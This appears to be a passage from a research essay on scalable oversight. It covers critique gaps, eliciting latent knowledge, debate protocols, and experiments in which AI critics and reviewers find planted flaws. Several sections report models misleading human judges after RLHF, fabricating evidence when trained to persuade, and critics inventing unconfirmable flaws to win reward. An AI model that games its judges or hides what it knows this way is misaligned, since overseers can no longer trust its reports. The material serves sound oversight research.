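They mostly used N = 2. One way they measured quality was by how often people preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one from the same model. On this measure, with N = 2, generation scores 50% by definition, and discrimination and critique can each score at most 75%. The discriminator-critique gap is the discrimination score minus the critique score. If discrimination scored 62% and critique 58%, the four-point gap would suggest that the model's estimates reflected problems that its critiques did not convey.

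The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a satisfiability task with three variables in each clause, but negative for addition and for RACE, a reading comprehension test. As models grew, the gap stayed about the same on summaries and may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, while the trend on RACE was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close it in general.

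The gap can be negative because the critic can propose a flaw it has little confidence in and let the judge reject it if it is wrong. The discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues also imagine a common security vulnerability that no human knows about. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to pass code that contains it, while a critic trained to predict what people can confirm might point it out.

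Positive gaps are harder to interpret. A discriminator might recognise a careless contractor's writing style and guess that the summary is poor, without having found a flaw to report. The scoring also mixes unspoken knowledge with the ceiling. If the critic states a real flaw and the person wrongly dismisses it, the critique score falls as if the critic had said nothing. Such dismissals can't explain the gap on 3-SAT, where a program judged the critiques without error. They probably explain little of the gap on summaries, which people could assess in about ten minutes, but they could explain much more on harder tasks.

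Leike called the measured gap "surprisingly small". His team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, even in a set of code samples made for the purpose. Still, he worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

Sometimes a critic doesn't mention a flaw because it wasn't told to look for one. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on problems with flawed premises. The models generally objected far more often when told to check for errors, and o4-mini objected unprompted only 4% of the time. Other unspoken knowledge is harder to access. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes inserted into their written reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponds to noticing errors,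 and they could control error detection by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its supervisors can't check the report. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a camera that watches a diamond. One model, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal state. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the diamond. The predictor may represent the theft internally even though the footage looks normal.

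A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge directly would report that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe, would report that it is still there. People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations both reporters give the same answers. Training therefore does not favour the honest reporter, and it may favour the simulator if the simulator is simpler or faster.

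The center received 197 proposals for solving the problem and described counterexamples to the main types. Giving people AI assistants does not solve it, because a reporter could learn to simulate what the assisted people would believe. Using a series of increasingly careful evaluators has a similar weakness, because the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator more careful than any in the series, and even that evaluator could miss some kinds of tampering. These counterexamples rely on pessimistic assumptions, and the center does not estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

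In a medical example that Leike retells from the same line of research, an AI system predicts biological processes very well but struggles to explain them. It designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body. Even with a similarly capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without testing it on patients, and trials would miss very slow side effects.

The drug example also shows how similar unspoken knowledge and unconfirmable flaws can be. A critic that only gives the drug a low rating has left the flaw unspoken. If the critic says that the drug will damage the liver after twenty years, it has stated the flaw, but a judge who can't follow the biology may have to wait twenty years to confirm it. The statement is still useful because the judge now knows where to look, and it may be reason enough to refuse the drug.

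### From an unconfirmable claim to an obfuscated argument

The judge could respond to such a claim by asking the critic for its reasons, in steps small enough to check. These might cover how the body breaks down the drug, how quickly a by-product accumulates and what that by-product does to liver cells, each with supporting steps of its own. Suppose the critic gives a good explanation in 10,000 steps that the judge could check one at a time. A critic that had invented the damage might also produce 10,000 steps, with a single false one that the policy couldn't find. The policy could defend a dangerous drug in the same way.

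The judge then has a long argument that is impractical to search instead of a short claim that is impossible to confirm. This is an improvement only if one of the models can find the errors. Small doubts also add up, even when everyone is honest. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them hold.

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids obfuscation by making a debater write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. The opponent can then check all of it, and the judge needs to examine only one disputed step. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but writing out the argument can take a great deal of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, for software, the policy would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough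 to answer any plausible critique in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid this effort by changing who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, while Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely various claims are to be true.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the original claim is true.
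2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth is connected. For example, he can say that each of ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true and also that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that subclaim and continue until they reach one that a person judges directly.

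In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The rewards are larger in later rounds.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to find it. Here he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the original claim is false. Alice will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which his estimate is only ten points too low. If she hides an error the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She gains very little because she can't point to a serious mistake in his probabilities.

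Bob does not always know how many errors there are, but his estimates only have to be indistinguishable from the truth for Alice, meaning that across many questions she has almost no way to exploit the difference. The proof starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell the estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts them so that she no longer can. A limited number of adjustments is enough, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

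Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on his computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

### The stability condition

Bob can also attack true claims by spreading his doubts. Suppose Alice honestly splits a true claim into 100 subclaims that must all hold. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. This implies that the whole claim is false, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't gain much by challenging any single estimate.

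The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. Suppose random errors change the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If 100 subclaims must all hold, ρ is 100. If the claim is that most of 300 studies support a drug, and 200 do, at least a quarter of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

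With these definitions, the paper proves that if Alice can split a question stably and answer all the subclaims, honesty earns her at least a fixed positive reward on average, whatever Bob does. It also proves that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Only the first result depends on stability. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so both lose on average.

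An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and the paper's three newer authors found and fixed the error by July 2026. The corrected guarantee against dishonesty is still an average over many questions, and it applies when Bob responds to a fixed strategy of Alice's.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. In its protocol, Bob wins at once if he shows that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. If Alice falsely claims that 200 of the 300 studies support the drug, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a study she has misreported. Over five levels of equally stable splits, his chance of exposing a falsehood is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would probably be enough.

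Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only use of human judgment is to ask for verdicts. If every step of an argument must hold, such a protocol has to check more or less all of them.

### How much the protocol changes

When the protocol first appeared, researchers disagreed in online comments about how much it should change people's views of obfuscated arguments. One commenter, who had worked on the 2020 physics debates, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change them much. The commenter argued that a judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was keeping the honest ones, and the commenter did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Another participant suggested that most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it threatened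 only honest arguments, so the result should be significant news to them.

Both wanted more experiments. The honest physics debaters may have used poor tactics, and perhaps could have made more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. In one proposed test, debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, and they could see the proof but the judge could not.

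In supervision by critique, the effect of rejecting unstable arguments depends on whether the policy or the critic has the burden of proof. If the policy must prove that its output is sound, this rule rejects some good outputs but lets few bad ones through. If the critic must prove that the output is flawed, the rule also rejects true flaw claims that depend on an unstable argument, and those flaws go uncorrected. The argument about liver damage is of this kind if it is a single chain of steps that must all be correct.

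### The last step still needs a judge

Even a stable argument ends with a human judge's verdict in the last round, which the theory treats as the correct answer. An honest Alice can expect to gain because any false estimate of Bob's must eventually conflict with either his own later estimates or that verdict. If the judge can only guess, the conflict may never arise, or it may count against the honest debater.

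If the drug debate depends on whether a by-product harms liver cells over decades, and the judge has no way to tell, both debaters' best strategy is to predict the judge's guess. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves systematic errors in human judgments to future work.

Lechner and colleagues observe that research on scalable oversight generally assumes that an AI can certify its answers to the judge. An obfuscated argument can arise even when that assumption holds, because the judge could recognise the false step if someone found it. The assumption fails at the verifiable-flaw ceiling, where the judge cannot confirm a flaw even after the AI points it out.

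## Why true and invented flaw claims can look the same to a judge

A judge who cannot confirm a real flaw usually cannot rule out an invented one either. Saunders and colleagues listed among the limitations of their method that misleading critiques of good outputs "may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs". In their experiment, contractors who saw model-written critiques of a summary reported more flaws than contractors who saw none, but they may have accepted some false claims. To check, the researchers relied on writers they had asked to hide a flaw in a summary, who could say which critiques were right. Nobody has that prior knowledge of a flaw that the policy produced by accident.

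### Where the symmetry begins

In the file server example, a judge who can run the critic's requests can check the claim against how the server responds. If the alleged leak depends on timing that nobody can reproduce, the judge has only the text of the claim, and a critic that found nothing could write much the same text, naming the same modules and equally plausible timings.

A critic can make a false claim without lying. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and maintainers of open-source software receive similar false reports from people who use AI tools. A judge who can't check a claim can't tell whether it is true, a mistake, or a lie.

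In practice, true and false claims gradually become harder to tell apart as the judge's own knowledge runs out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first discussion was about a question the student felt sure of. When the model disagreed with the student, it won 84% of these discussions if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was arguing for a falsehood. In the last discussion, about a question the student felt unsure of, the truth had no detectable advantage. In one experiment the model won 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The conversations were short, and the model was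 an adviser, not a critic. Still, the students seem to have resisted false arguments mainly when they already knew something to check them against.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The critic flags all 100, but it also makes false claims about 270 (30%) of the 900 sound ones. Of the 370 flags, 100 are right, so a flagged output has a 27% chance of being flawed. How much the judge gains by checking the claims depends on how well the verdicts match the truth.

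| How the judge treats the 370 claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 90 | 27 | 77% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| Accepts 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones | 60 | 216 | 22% |

Filtering claims by coin toss halves their number but doesn't help the judge tell which are true. The result in the last row could happen because a critic that invents flaws can choose the most convincing story, while an honest critic has to report the actual flaw, even if it is hard to explain.

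Suppose the developers reward the critic for every claim the judge accepts. If the judge decides by coin toss, the critic can expect 185 acceptances from its 370 flags, but 500 if it flags all 1,000 outputs. A flagged output then has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, which is what the judge would have assumed without a critic. Flagging everything increases the critic's reward even with the good judge in the first row, because acceptances rise from 117 to 180.

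For the good judge, a penalty solves this. If the critic gains a point for each accepted claim and loses one for each rejected claim, a true claim earns 0.8 points on average and a false one loses 0.8. If the judge tosses a coin, both average zero, and a larger penalty would then make the critic keep quiet about everything, including real flaws. When the verdict doesn't depend on the truth, rewards based only on the verdict can't favour true claims over false ones.

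### Three rules for claims that nobody can settle

Suppose the judge can't confirm or refute any of the 370 claims but still has to do something with them.

One rule is to accept all of these claims. The policy then loses reward for 370 outputs, 270 of which were sound. The critic can exploit this rule by inventing flaws, and once it flags every output, training no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

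If the judge instead ignores the claims, all 1,000 outputs pass, including the 100 flawed ones. This rule favours the policy by not penalising it for flaws that nobody can confirm.

The judge can also discard every output with an unresolved claim against it and give the critic no reward for the claim. In the example, this leaves 630 outputs, all of them sound, but discards 270 good ones. Losing 270 good drug designs to avoid 100 harmful ones might be acceptable, though the same trade would be hard to justify for routine office work. This rule also lets a critic with any incentive to block an output do so by making a claim that nobody can refute. And if the critic acts only to earn reward, it has no incentive to report real flaws that the judge can't confirm.

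Discarding outputs also leaves open how training should treat them. If they get a low score, the policy is no better off than if the judge had accepted the claims. If training leaves them out, the policy learns nothing from them, as if the judge had ignored the claims. So the rule does more to protect the people who would have used the outputs than to correct the policy.

### What models learn when approval is the reward

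The worked example assumes that a model rewarded for approval will find ways to get it without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this assumption on policies. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

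People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after its training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people judged to be right (the false positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task (QuALITY) and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task (APPS).

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. In another comparison, models trained on actual correctness misled people far less.

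Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model being trained saw a version cut so short that in 86–88% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

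They then repeated one version of the reading experiment with a newer model, the full passage and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

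Wen and colleagues responded that the reward model's limitations were part of the design, because real evaluators often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues replied that Wen's paper never mentions this. Their own evidence is incomplete, because they did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model or rerun the version of the reading task that produced the 24.1-point rise. They found a milder problem with the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

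The reading experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may be more relevant to the verifiable-flaw ceiling, because a reward model judging without the passage can't confirm any answer. But the policy usually couldn't find the right answer either, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that can find it would give a more convincing wrong answer instead.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each model had the full list of evidence and had to persuade a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% convinced, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with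 larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication.

In the experiment, a stubborn juror drew out more fabrication than a neutral one, so scepticism alone may make the problem worse. Training also made the prosecutors worse at recognising fabricated claims, so a critic trained this way might lose track of which of the flaws it reports are real. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for dishonest methods. They could identify fabrications because each trial had a fixed list of evidence to compare with the claims, which a judge at the ceiling does not have.

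### Judging the critic instead of the claim

People face a similar problem when two experts disagree in front of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. A statement is "esoteric" for a novice who cannot find out whether it is true. Goldman argued that a novice who can't follow the experts' reasons may still have indirect evidence about which expert has better ones. In supervision by critique, the policy and the critic are the rival experts and the judge is the novice.

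A novice can compare two experts indirectly by how well they argue. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman trusted speed and smoothness much less, because a well-coached witness can have both. A language model can write a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, and a judge who can't assess the reply can't tell whether it answers the objection.

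In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model argued against answers that students had got right and felt about 95% sure of. A one-line message giving the wrong answer changed the minds of 17% of them, while a conversation changed the minds of 42%. Model judges have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But the models were persuaded less often when their original answer was right.

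### Agreement among copies

A judge might instead ask several critics. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes and are "merely his clones". Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many followers there are. AI critics can be copies of the same model, so their agreement may add nothing either.

Goldman's proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a claim. In the worked example, the odds that an output is flawed start at 1 to 9. The critic flags every flawed output and 30% of the sound ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That gives the 27% chance calculated above. When a second critic, Y, agrees with the first critic, X, the odds are multiplied again by

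P(Y flags it, given that X did and it is flawed) / P(Y flags it, given that X did and it is sound).

If Y is as accurate as X and its errors are independent of X's, this ratio is also about 3.3, and the chance of a flaw rises to 55%. A third such critic raises it to 80%. If Y repeats all of X's flags, or 80% of them regardless of whether they are right, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 27%. A more realistic copy might repeat all of X's true flags and 80% of its false ones, which raises the chance only to 32%.

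The value of a second critic's agreement as evidence therefore depends on whether it would have noticed if the first critic was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The second critic may have reached its view by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments, or it may have examined the first critic's reasons and looked for objections the first had missed. Asking the same model the same question ten times provides neither kind of check. A critic from another developer is a better choice, though it may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data.

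Copies do have an advantage in finding flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both policy and critic because they expected the critic to know about any mistake the policy knew about. A judge may need a copy to find flaws and a different model to give a second opinion.

### Interests and track records

Goldman also advised novices to consider what the experts stand to gain. He cited a finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Developers know how they reward a critic, so they can discount the claims of one that is rewarded for getting its claims accepted, as a reader discounts a company's study of its own drug. But they don't know exactly what the critic learned from those rewards. If the policy and the critic learned from the same human ratings,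 they may also share a bias. Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that novices are often in this position, where the experts may all be biased or there is no way to know which ones are.

Even a judge who notices that a critic is unreliable may not know why. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model was instructed to argue for wrong answers. Students who had talked to this consistently wrong model, and had seen the correct answers, thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

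Goldman thought past success was perhaps the best evidence available to a novice. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can see whether it was right. After enough correct predictions, a novice has good reason to trust the forecaster.

A model's track record helps a judge only if the judge learns whether its past claims were true. Jones and colleagues gave students four conversations with a model that was always right or always wrong, followed by one in which it argued for a wrong answer. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when students saw that the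 model had been wrong.

Developers can test an AI critic on thousands of outputs whose flaws they know, whereas a juror can't investigate an expert witness's past cases. But the critic's record on those outputs is hard to apply to claims that nobody can confirm. We can trust an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 because the same methods predict next year's, which we can check. A critic may not be as consistent. It may be right about 95% of confirmable flaws because training penalised its false claims about them, while nothing in training discouraged it from inventing flaws that nobody can confirm. Its accuracy on unconfirmable flaws could then be anywhere from very high to very low.

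Developers could test part of this by recording claims that nobody can settle today and scoring them when new tools, further study or an accident reveals the answer. This would closely follow Goldman's eclipse example. Scoring would take years for slow-acting flaws such as the drug that damages the liver, and claims about flaws that never come to light could not be scored.

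## Experiments with planted flaws

Judges who accept more flaw claims with a critic's help may be catching more real flaws, or the critic may only be persuasive. To find out which, researchers plant a flaw in an output, record what it is, and check whether judges find it with and without help.

Leike recommended this method, which he called targeted perturbations, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Researchers deliberately improve or worsen some of a model's answers, keep the judges and the model the same, and vary only the kind of assistance. They can then measure the judges' speed and accuracy. Leike expected measures like this to guide progress for a while, but not all the way to a lasting solution to alignment.

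### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment with planted flaws in 2022, using summaries of short texts. A contractor wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a passage, a second summary with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and a critique that would expose the flaw. Other contractors, who had not seen the passage before, listed every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a model.

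Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also assessed the contractors' other objections, and judged 71% of those made with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it. So assistance did not make contractors noticeably less careful about each objection, but it did lead them to make more. They averaged 0.96 valid objections per summary with assistance and 0.62 without. These figures imply that invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

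Even with the critic's help, contractors found only 45% of the planted flaws. The result doesn't show how many of the missed flaws the critic had mentioned and the contractor had dismissed, and only those bear on the ceiling. The task was also easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

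McAleese and colleagues studied planted flaws in code in 2024. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one illustration, a function is supposed to return n separate empty lists, but the altered version returns the same list n times, so a change to one changes them all. The researchers asked contractors to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

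A known bug made critiques easier to grade. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or had invented a problem. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspected that less consistent ratings caused this.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

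The researchers also tested bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had already noticed. CriticGPT's advantage over people was smaller on these bugs. In the detailed results, raters preferred its critiques to human critiques in 62.8% of cases and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The 63% in the paper's abstract is the first figure rounded, and the 63% on OpenAI's web page is the second. Raters preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to those from unassisted people 60.4% of the time.

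Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers built a search procedure to adjust this balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques and scores each by the reward model's rating plus a bonus for every passage of code it comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

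Adding a person improved the balance between comprehensiveness and invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. These critiques were also more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

After reinforcement learning on data that came mostly from planted bugs, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, though the search procedure partly compensated. Humans may still have been able to confirm the omitted errors. But training only on flaws that people can plant gives a critic no incentive to report other kinds.

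In a further test, CriticGPT critiqued ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. Contractors who saw its critiques found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating in only 6% of cases. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, so there was no independent record of how many of the extra objections were right.

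### Errors annotated by experts

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions to harder problems, with experts' explanations of what is wrong. The problems cover medicine, law, mathematics, science, code and Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar. Some of the errors are natural, as in the set of medical exam questions, where models made the mistakes and clinicians annotated them. For graduate-level science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions.

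They scored models separately on telling whether a solution was flawed and on identifying the same error as the expert. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed on the science questions, but worse at identifying the error. The table gives the best model's results on identifying the error.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
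| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about programs that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |

The human figures measure how often experts found the annotated error unaided, not how often they could have confirmed it after someone pointed it out. The scores in the third row may be low partly because the programmers who annotated these arguments often disagreed about what the error was.

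On the science questions, the best model identified the experts' error 69% of the time. When o3 could also see a correct solution, it agreed with the experts 79% of the time. Some of the failures were therefore cases where the model missed an error it could recognise by comparing the flawed solution with a correct one.

Recchia and colleagues tested models only on items that experts had marked as reliable, meaning the question and answer choices were unambiguous. That left 222 of the 319 medical solutions. In the sets with sentence-by-sentence annotations, they also excluded sentences on which the experts had no majority verdict. A benchmark needs dependable labels, but this selection removes some of the cases most likely to contain an unconfirmable flaw.

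### Errors planted in scientific papers

Errors are harder to find in a scientific paper, because the faulty line may be surrounded by many pages of sound work. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models to insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers. Each error was intended to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages.

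Newer models have scored higher on other tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing system built on GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of errors planted in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 357 planted errors, and the best systems caught 70.6% of those in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine-learning papers. All these models were released by mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

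Many of the misses were failures of attention or search:

- **Different systems missed different errors.** Six models together caught 83.3% of the errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, and all of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of 100.
- **Instructions mattered.** Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code detailed reviewing instructions instead of a one-sentence request, and its detection rate in astrophysics rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.
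- **Some systems didn't look.** Claude Code could download the papers that an article cited, but it never did. A system that had to read them caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. Litvak had found the first batch of errors too easy, so he started deleting information as well as altering it. From one paper, for example, he removed the details of preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Even the errors that no system found were confirmable, because a reader who is told that such a statement is missing can check by searching the paper.

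These tests are less informative about false claims. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Most of the other comments concerned the original papers, whose own errors nobody had catalogued, so Litvak could not tell how many were right. Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, and users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. The most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

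Zubeldia and colleagues estimated false alarms using copies of the papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. But these classifications came from models and software, and objections they could not settle were counted as ambiguous rather than false. Across the leading systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An algebra program checked the mathematics, while a panel of models assessed the general objections. The systems may be worse at mathematics, but part of the difference could arise because the panel accepted objections that a stricter check would have rejected.

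*PRISM* (2026) compared reviewers on flaws that nobody had planted. One AI system found 64% of a pool of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws this system reported were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of another system's. The true rates may be higher because the checking process tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones.

### Why these flaws are confirmable

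A person who plants a flaw and writes the matching critique has to understand both, so at least one human can confirm the flaw. Experiments with planted flaws show that critics help people notice and locate them, often by a wide margin, but the experiments can't show what happens when nobody could confirm the flaw.

Let r be the share of confirmable flaws that a critic and a judge catch together, and let u be the share of all real flaws that the judge couldn't confirm. Together they catch r × (1 − u) of the real flaws. An experiment with planted flaws estimates r but not u, so it would give the same result whether u is 5% or 60%. If r is 70%, the critic and judge catch about 67% of the real flaws when u is 5%, but only 28% when u is 60%.

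Using natural errors makes r more realistic but doesn't reveal u, because a person still has to label the errors. McAleese and colleagues pointed out that a person had already caught their natural bugs, and that these bugs were easier to spot and less severe than the planted ones. Retracted papers have a similar problem. Xi and colleagues note that retraction notices often don't identify the exact error, and that one group had to annotate errors by hand, ending up with 91 in 83 papers. That collection would have left out any error that no annotator could pin down.

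Statistical correction can't recover the missing flaws either. Litvak suggests using the rate at which reviewing systems catch each type of error to estimate how common it is. If they catch only 10% of some type in tests, the true number is about ten times the number they find in real papers. Litvak acknowledges that this fails for types that no system can catch. It also fails for flaws that nobody can confirm, because the number of confirmed cases is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

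However, a particular judge may be unable to confirm a flaw that its planter can confirm. A physicist could plant an error that a history student could not confirm even after reading a perfect critique. Researchers use such differences in expertise in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result. These experiments can test what happens above the non-experts' ceiling, but not above the experts' own.

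If a model planted an error too subtle for any person to understand, researchers would need some other way to know that it was an error. Zubeldia and colleagues restricted their models to objective errors in identifiable places and ran an automatic check on every edit. The record of the edit is also useful evidence, because a judge who trusts the original paper can compare the two versions. But people have to establish that the original was right, and Xi and colleagues relied on conference peer review for this in their test.

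### Flaws known by construction

A program or a mathematical fact can sometimes show researchers that an output is flawed even when no person has recognised the flaw. This is the best reply to the argument above because it separates what the experimenter knows from what people can confirm. The evidence given to the judge determines whether such experiments cover flaws above the ceiling.

Saunders and colleagues used four artificial tasks of this kind and graded both answers and critiques with programs. In one, the model adds 505579 and 900050 and gets 1505629. The right critique is that the second digit should be 4, which anyone can confirm by redoing the sum. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers, so the design builds in the assumption that is in doubt.

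An experiment could use an artificial task such as the power grid example with only 20 switches. A computer can try all the settings, about a million, so the experimenter can know whether a critic is right that none of them works after a certain failure. The experimenter could then give judges working by hand a mix of true and false claims of this kind and measure whether they can tell them apart.

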